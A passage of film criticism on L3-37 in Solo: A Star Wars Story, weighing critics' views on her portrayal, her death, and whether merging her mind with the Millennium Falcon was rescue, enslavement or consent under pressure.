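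Many critics who wanted a pansexual character were unimpressed. Megan Farokhmanesh of The Verge, quoted in The Root's *Star Wars Writer Confirms Lando Calrissian Is Pansexual*, called Lando a "piss-poor shot at representation" because his apparent interest in a female droid leaves heterosexual relationships as the default. Farokhmanesh also objected to Kasdan's comment that Lando "doesn't make any hard and fast rules", since people have long confused pansexuality with promiscuity.

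The Coherent Cats post explains the objection more fully, arguing that pansexuality concerns gender, not attraction to machines. If "all genders" comes to mean men, women and robots, people who are neither men nor women are grouped with the non-humans. L3-37 is also plainly female, so a viewer who had not read the interview would see a man who loves a woman. Kasdan could have pointed to the flirting between Lando and Han, but he talked about droids. The Week's *Star Wars is not about sex* objects for a different reason, ridiculing the idea that viewers should see a droid like C-3PO as a potential sex object.

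The objections to Kasdan's claim are sound, but they concern what he said about Lando more than anything L3-37 does. The blog post's important criticism of her portrayal is that the film makes her sympathetic by giving her a soft spot for a man. The writer sees her as the stereotype of a haughty feminist who secretly wants a man to look after her. L3-37 says nothing of the kind to Qi'ra, and presents herself as the one who has to let Lando down. But the film spends its longest quiet scene with her on her love life instead of letting her explain her politics to someone who was listening.

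### Fridging

Several critics who accused *Solo* of mocking L3-37 also accused it of "fridging" her. Fridging means killing a female character mainly to advance a male character's story. The comics writer Gail Simone named it after a *Green Lantern* comic in which the hero finds his girlfriend's body in a refrigerator. Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Let's Talk About SOLO's Darkest, Most Disturbing Twist* (2018) applies the term to two of the film's three main women, L3-37 and Val.

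Val (Thandiwe Newton) is Beckett's wife and a member of his gang. In the first half-hour she blows up a bridge with herself on it so the others can escape, but the gang loses the cargo anyway. /Film's writer calls this an egregious case of fridging but also says her death has no bearing on the story. The two claims cannot both be quite right, because a fridged character's death has to motivate somebody. A writer for The Mary Sue disliked the death just as much but did not think it was technically fridging.

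Kasdan's explanation brings it closer to one. According to CinemaBlend's *Solo's Writer Thinks Thandie Newton Was Too Good*, he had always planned for Beckett's crew to die in the robbery, leaving Beckett with only Han and Chewbacca. Val's death therefore makes room for Han, as does the death of the gang's male pilot in the same robbery. Kasdan also wrote that Newton may have been "too good and too interesting" in the part. The A.V. Club's *Solo writer confirms that Thandie Newton was too good for Solo* reports that this remark drew further criticism. Newton's own objection, quoted by ComicBookMovie, stands whether or not the term fits. She said that Val was the first Black woman with a real role in a Star Wars film, and that killing her was "a big, big mistake".

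/Film's writer argues that L3-37 dies so that Lando can feel bad and the Falcon can have her mind. The point about Lando is weak, because he grieves but does not seek revenge, take up her cause or do anything else he would not have done with her alive. Han gains much more. Her data lets him make the Kessel Run, the feat of flying he boasts about in the 1977 film, and her death frees the co-pilot's seat. If fridging includes killing a woman to advance any man's story, L3-37's death qualifies because it advances Han's.

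Punch Drunk Critics' *'Solo' And The Ridiculous Outrage Over L3-37* rejects the charge that the film uses her death to serve someone else's plot. The writer argues that she was never helpless, that she fought and died for a cause she believed in, and that her story continues in the ship. The first two points are true but do not answer the charge, because a character can die bravely and still have her death used that way. The writer also jokes that a woman does the hard work and "the dude gets all the credit", which is close to the critics' complaint.

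The treatment of Qi'ra and Enfys Nest makes it harder to claim that *Solo* simply disposes of its women. Qi'ra survives, kills the crime boss who controlled her and takes a higher place in his organisation. Birth.Movies.Death. still describes her mainly as a motive for Han, and in a review for Tor.com, Emmet Asher-Perrin objected that the film shows the boss treating her as a possession and then hurries back to the fun. Asher-Perrin thought *Solo* had inherited its harsh treatment of women from westerns, and counted L3-37's fate as part of the same pattern. But Asher-Perrin also thought the ending partly made up for this, because Han gives the stolen fuel to Enfys Nest, a young woman who leads a band of rebels.

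Like L3-37, Nest leads an uprising against an unjust power, and the film treats her with complete respect, even if /Film's writer finds her more a symbol than a character. It also respects Chewbacca's fight for the Wookiees. The filmmakers evidently didn't want to ridicule rebels in general, or women who lead them, since they made only the droid-led rebellion comic. This weakens the claim that L3-37 is an attack on feminism, but it supports the suspicion that the film doesn't take droids seriously.

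### Can audiences laugh at her and still think she is right?

The filmmakers do not seem to have intended contempt, whatever the result on screen. Waller-Bridge spoke of L3-37 as having "a sort of rage that's fueled by injustice". Jonathan Kasdan read Kate Gardner's article in The Mary Sue, *The Way the Solo Novel Treats Female Droid L3-37 Is Horrifying*, which says the film paints L3-37's quest for droid rights as a joke. Gardner reported in The Mary Sue's *Sorry Jon Kasdan, but We Still Don't Buy Val's Treatment in Solo* that he had praised the article in a list of facts about the film. His praise doesn't mean he agreed with her, but it would be odd from someone who had set out to ridicule activists.

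The scenes are more ambiguous. Pop Culture Detective argues that audiences are supposed to find L3-37 absurd because a droid is demanding freedom, and to sigh along with the people around her. No living character tells her that she has a point, but nobody refutes her either. Lando has no answer to "Equal rights?", and the only person who argues with her about droids makes them fight for money.

Viewers could therefore get very different impressions. The cognitive scientist Alan Jern, writing in Nautilus, noticed that her companions roll their eyes but was thrilled to hear someone in Star Wars finally say what he had thought for years. The Mary Sue's retrospective *'Star Wars' Continues To Fail Its Droids* recalls that many people saw her as a bad parody, but credits the Kessel revolt with linking the plight of droids to that of slaves.

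Comedy does not have to discredit a cause, as the Los Angeles Review of Books essayist shows with an example from Harry Potter. Hermione Granger founds a society to free the house-elves, and its initials spell S.P.E.W. Her friend Ron laughs, and so do readers. But readers have already seen an elf named Dobby suffer beatings and punish himself by shutting his fingers in an oven door, so they suspect she is right. The essayist thinks J. K. Rowling gets readers to laugh and then makes them uncomfortable about it, and that *Solo* never creates that discomfort.

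A defender of the film could reply that Star Wars had its equivalent of the Dobby scenes decades earlier, when it showed droids being tortured in Jabba's palace. Viewers who remember that have a reason to believe L3-37 before she makes her case, but *Solo* does little to remind them of it.

The jokes also differ in what they make fun of. When L3-37 tells Qi'ra that Lando is in love with her, the joke is about her vanity, which doesn't discredit her politics. When she tells DD-BD to free his brothers or sisters "or something", the joke is about her impatience. She makes the "Equal rights?" joke herself, at Lando's expense. It would work just as well if she were a human slave, but then Lando's eye-roll would make him a villain. Viewers are supposed to go on finding him charming, which is much easier if they don't take a droid's freedom as seriously as a person's.

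## Is joining the Millennium Falcon a rescue or an enslavement?

The jokes stop when gunfire hits L3-37 on the landing pad at Kessel. Lando is wounded going back for her and loses half her body on the way. Wookieepedia describes him holding her in his lap and wishing he had never taken the job. She answers him, then shuts down soon after the ship leaves the planet.

An Imperial blockade closes the usual route, and Han proposes flying into the Maelstrom, a huge storm of gas and debris. When Lando objects, Han reminds him of his boast about L3-37's navigational database and suggests uploading her neural core into the ship's navigation computer. In the official site's illustrated synopsis, the discussion that follows is two lines long. Qi'ra asks, "Could we?" and Lando answers, "Theoretically."

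Lando takes the core out of L3-37's head, and Qi'ra plugs it into the cockpit while Han flies the Falcon for the first time. GameSpot's *Star Wars: Solo Writer Takes Us Behind-The-Scenes On The Spin-Off* includes notes in which Jonathan Kasdan called the moment Han takes the pilot's seat "as good as this movie gets". The ship escapes. Later, Han tracks Lando to a gambling den, steals the card Lando keeps up his sleeve for cheating, and wins the Falcon from him. In dialogue that MovieQuotesandMore reproduces, Han says of the ship during the game, "She belongs with me," and neither man mentions the droid inside it.

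A /Film article on the scene complains that the crew shows "absolutely zero hesitation". It compares L3-37's fate to an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which copies of people's minds run smart homes, and a technician breaks their will to resist. The writer grants that the crew was in mortal danger, and L3-37 could not have answered a question anyway. Lando's behavior afterwards is harder to excuse. Once the crew lands safely, he has time to think about what she would want before he bets the ship, but nothing in the film suggests that he does.

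A tie-in story gives a good idea of what L3-37 would have said about joining the Millennium Falcon. In Wookieepedia's summary, someone at the lodge on Vandor has wired the mind of a protocol droid, SV-38P, into the bar's circuits so that she can translate for the bartender. L3-37 protests that SV-38P is a person, not a piece of furniture. She sits at the end of the bar to keep SV-38P company, and brings the bartender spare parts so that he can rebuild the droid one day. L3-37's friends later do much the same thing to her, but nobody collects parts to rebuild her.

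### C-3PO and the "peculiar dialect"

In *The Empire Strikes Back* (1980), the Falcon's faster-than-light engine fails, and C-3PO asks the ship's computer what is wrong. He tells Han that he doesn't know where the ship learned to communicate, but "it has the most peculiar dialect". The line was a small joke about an eccentric ship for almost forty years, until *Solo* turned it into a remark about L3-37. Fans call this a retcon, in which a later story changes the meaning of events in an earlier one.

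The official Star Wars Twitter account endorsed the new meaning on May 31, 2018, six days after the film opened. It posted C-3PO's line with the ship's name spelled "MilL3nnium Falcon", and told a young fan who had noticed the connection, "The Force is strong with her, Nico!" Gizmodo and Michelle Jaworski's Daily Dot article, *‘Solo’ puts an ‘Empire Strikes Back’ scene in a new light*, both took the posts as official confirmation that L3-37 is now the mind of the ship.

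In /Film's *How L3-37 Makes Us Reinterpret A Classic 'Star Wars' Moment*, Jonathan Kasdan said the idea of fusing the Falcon's personality with L3-37's came out of conversations with his father, Lord and Miller about how she could be a great character and also "a part of the story we didn't realize was there". He thought this "does actually enrich the other movies". His interviewer had left the cinema disappointed that the older films never acknowledged her, until a friend mentioned C-3PO's line.

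Kasdan has a point, because the older films already treat the Falcon as temperamental, and the retcon explains why. The Playlist called the upload poignant and noted that it also explains, rather weirdly, why Han and Lando call the ship "her". Pop Culture Detective objects that the writers did this to L3-37 only as a callback to a random line. That is overstated, since early versions of the story had already linked her to the ship by building its navigation computer into her body. Still, Kasdan defends the upload as a benefit to the other films and doesn't address what L3-37 loses.

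### No body, no voice, no way out

A 2018 Birth.Movies.Death. essay makes a detailed case against the merger. It asks readers to imagine being a droid with limbs, senses and a drive to do right by others, who dies and then wakes inside a ship's computer, "made to serve a single navigational purpose". It then reinterprets the older films. In this reading, when the Falcon won't respond to Han's controls, L3-37 is refusing an order, and when he gets his tools out, he is torturing her until she obeys. When the computer suggests going to Bespin, where Lando lives, she is trying to return to him. The ship's years in a junkyard before *The Force Awakens* (2015) would be "a fine way for a droid to lose her mind".

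The essay also argues that the ship may truly belong with Lando, since its computer was his trusted friend. By L3-37's own principles, it should belong to neither Lando nor Han.

Kate Gardner's article in The Mary Sue focuses on who ends up controlling L3-37. Gardner writes that Han had no respect for L3-37 while she was alive, and that he will now tell her where to go for years while she can't say anything about it. Pop Culture Detective calls her end "a fate worse than death" because her friends turn her from an independent being into a possession, which one of them gambles away.

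C-3PO's remark makes sense only if the ship talks, so the complaint that she has no voice is overstated. The novelization of *The Last Jedi*, which came out shortly before *Solo*, gives the Falcon three quarrelling droid brains. R2-D2 tells one of them romantic gossip and dirty jokes, and Jaworski was sure that this one was L3-37. But she can converse only with other droids, so the people who decide where the ship goes need an interpreter to understand her. That is a serious loss for someone who spent her life arguing with them.

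The complaints about ownership and escape are stronger. Before the merger, L3-37 could at least walk away. Now whoever wins the ship gets her too. Inverse found the use of her brain "pretty macabre" but thought it gave her a way to live beyond her "death", and suggested that a sequel might undo it. Emmet Asher-Perrin also imagined Lando moving her into a new body. Without that, Asher-Perrin wrote, the film had murdered its first female droid or taken away her autonomy as soon as it had introduced her. No sequel followed, and the merger stops looking like a rescue if L3-37 is never let out of the ship.

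### Her mind or only her maps?

These objections hold only if L3-37 is really in the ship. If the crew copied only her charts, they enslaved nobody. In that case, she died after the escape from Kessel, and her friends used her charts to save themselves.

Some details in the film fit this reading. Han wants the database, and the official synopsis describes Qi'ra plugging in "L3's database". The Birth.Movies.Death. essay accepts that someone could argue for this reading, but rejects it because of how Lando talks. In the essay's paraphrase, he says she is part of the ship now and refers to her making decisions inside it. In the last scene aboard the Falcon, a screen behind Han and Chewbacca also shows L3-37 calibrating, though a navigation program could do that without containing a person.

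L3-37's biography on the official site supports both readings. It describes Lando uploading her "extensive knowledge of maps and star systems", which sounds like data, but says this allowed her "to live on in a new form". That phrase could be figurative, as when people say the dead live on in their work, but together with the Twitter posts it suggests that Lucasfilm wants audiences to think of her as alive.

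/Film's *Let's Dwell On L3-37* asks, "But is it really her?" The writer doubts it because her personality, the best thing about her, never shows in the ship. The older films aren't evidence that she is gone, because their makers had not thought of her yet. But *Solo* had its whole last act to show the ship doing something recognisably hers. Lando's remarks are the film's best evidence that she is still there, but he is a grieving friend who may be comforting himself.

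### The conversation in the novel

Mur Lafferty's *Expanded Edition* removes most of the doubt by telling the merger from L3-37's point of view. Steve (2018) reproduces the scene in *Does L3-37 Dream Of Electric Sheep?*, a post on the fan site TheForce.Net.

L3-37 wakes up ready to tell Lando what she thinks of the situation and discovers that she has no head. She can see into every room through the ship's cameras and hear the sweat dripping from Lando's face. The Falcon, which Lafferty writes as a group of gentle voices, asks why L3-37 is inside when she usually plugs in from outside. L3-37 asks for a new body so she can return to her seat. The voices explain that it isn't that easy, and that she can either die as the liberator of the droids on Kessel or join the ship and save everyone.

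"Ridiculous," she replies. "And be a slave inside a ship forever? No thank you." The cockpit lights flicker, and the reboot stalls.

The Falcon insists that being a ship isn't so bad. L3-37 points out that a ship goes exactly where its pilot tells it, and the Falcon answers that she did the same as a co-pilot. She says that was different because she could leave at any time. "But you never did," the Falcon tells her. "You chose that life." Its voices, now sharper, warn her that if she refuses, she will die, along with Lando and everyone else on board. L3-37 then realises where the voice is coming from, and that the reboot is almost done.

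L3 accuses the Falcon of tricking her. It replies that they could not have joined without her consent, and that she decided a while ago but couldn't admit it. At the end of the scene, the merged mind describes itself: "Not just the Falcon. Not just L3. We are new."

Lafferty named L3-37 as her favourite character to develop in the book. She said these scenes were hard to write, and that she wanted L3-37's "death or transformation -- whatever you want to call it" to be meaningful because the character meant a lot to many people. She chose not to say whether L3-37 had died.

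Readers reacted to the excerpt very differently. Steve found it heartbreaking but noble, and admired how the ship persuades L3-37 that she has only one option. CinemaBlend saw her as sacrificing her individuality so that the crew can live. Gardner was horrified. She wrote that the Falcon "sounds like a jerk", threatens L3-37 and her closest friend with death, and then gaslights her by telling her that she had already agreed.

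### Did she consent?

Gardner is right to worry about the consent, but the warning is not an ordinary threat. A robber who says "your money or your life" will do the killing himself, whereas a surgeon who tells a patient that she will die without an operation did not create the danger, and patients can validly consent under that kind of pressure. The Falcon is more like the surgeon, because it didn't send the fighters, and if they win, they will destroy the ship too.

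L3-37 never agrees to join the Falcon. Her only direct answer to the offer is "No thank you," and the joining is nearly complete by the time the Falcon explains what refusing would mean. Only the Falcon claims that she consented, and it wanted her to. Nobody would accept this claim from a surgeon who operated on a patient after she refused and then told her that deep down she had wanted it.

The scene contains some evidence for the ship's claim. The reboot stalls when L3-37 refuses, which suggests she can stop it, and later finishes, which suggests she has changed her mind. As the two merge, the Falcon also shifts from speaking in images to using sharp words, more like L3-37's own speech. The voice telling her what she has decided may therefore be partly hers. If so, she is admitting something to herself, but the merging also began before she agreed to it.

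Even if L3-37 had clearly agreed to join the Falcon, that would not have settled how long she should stay. She had often plugged into the ship to plot a course, and had always been able to unplug. This time the Falcon asks her to spend the rest of her existence in the ship to survive one flight. It says that getting her a new body isn't easy, but it never explains why joining must be permanent or why Lando couldn't remove her core after they landed.

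The Falcon's other argument is that L3-37's life with Lando was no freer. Gardner disagrees, writing that Lando makes it clear L3-37 can leave and that he "doesn't own her". In the film, however, Lando overrules her about Kessel and talks of having her memory wiped. The tie-in books support Gardner better, because in them L3-37 gets away with disobeying Lando. She goes on strike for a week after the restraining-bolt joke. Another time, when Lando asks her to restrain a stowaway, she tells him she is busy flying.

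L3-37 had some freedom and used it, though it seems to have depended on Lando's tolerance. Her never leaving him does not support the view that joining the Falcon was a rescue, just as a person who has happily lived in one town all her life has not agreed to be locked in it.

It is also unclear whom the agreement would bind. If the merged mind really is new, then the L3-37 who might have consented no longer exists, and the being that has to live as a ship never had a choice. Wookieepedia's summary of a later scene in the novel supports this reading. When Lando flies away from the planet Savareen, the last of L3-37's independent processes leaves a message on the ship's screen telling him that their time together has been fun, and then the merger finishes. The message reads like a farewell. On this version, L3-37 died a little later than the crew thought and part of her went into someone else,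 so they neither rescued nor enslaved her.

### A later story brings her back

Brittany N. Williams gave a different account in "Faith in an Old Friend", a short story in the anthology *From a Certain Point of View: The Empire Strikes Back* (2020). The official site published an excerpt under the title *L3-37 and the "Millennium Collective" Run the Falcon*. Williams said there she thinks of L3-37 every time she sees the ship, and wrote the story to check that "our girl is alright" and to let her meet Lando again.

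The story takes place during *The Empire Strikes Back*. L3-37 is one of three droid minds in the Falcon's computer. V5-T is a transport droid of a type that comes with every freighter of the Falcon's model, and ED-4 is a corporate spy droid uploaded before Lando and L3-37 saw the ship. Until she arrived, the other two had been a single consciousness with no interest in what it might once have been. L3-37 refused to give up her name and made sure that the others had names too. She calls the group the Millennium Collective. When C-3PO plugs in to ask about the engine, all three answer at once, which is why he finds the ship's dialect peculiar.

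Whereas Lafferty's L3-37 dissolves into something new, Williams's survives as herself, with her memories, her temper and a low opinion of C-3PO. She has also continued her work by teaching two droids to think of themselves as individuals. RetroZap's *Podcast Stardust #228* describes her as having made "a home and community" in the Falcon.

The story does much less to show that she is free. She misses the body she built and the partner she lost, though she is thankful not to be alone. In Wookieepedia's summary of the rest of the plot, she is annoyed that Lando gambled the ship away after all she did to save him. She still goes wherever Han flies her. The other two minds make the situation look worse because they imply that shipbuilders routinely put a droid's mind into every freighter of this kind. L3-37 seems to have made a home in a ship she cannot leave.

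In Williams's version, L3-37 both survives and is enslaved. Her friends saved her life, then kept or lost her as part of a ship.

When the Falcon reaches Lando's city, he comes aboard and remarks that the ship isn't the same without L3-37. She changes the cockpit display to show Kessel. He is beginning to understand when a guard interrupts to say Darth Vader wants to see him. In another tie-in story, Lando sits in the Falcon and finally speaks to her. "I never meant to let you go, Elthree," he says. He blames bad luck, supposes she may be angry, and apologises for losing her, but not for putting her in the ship.
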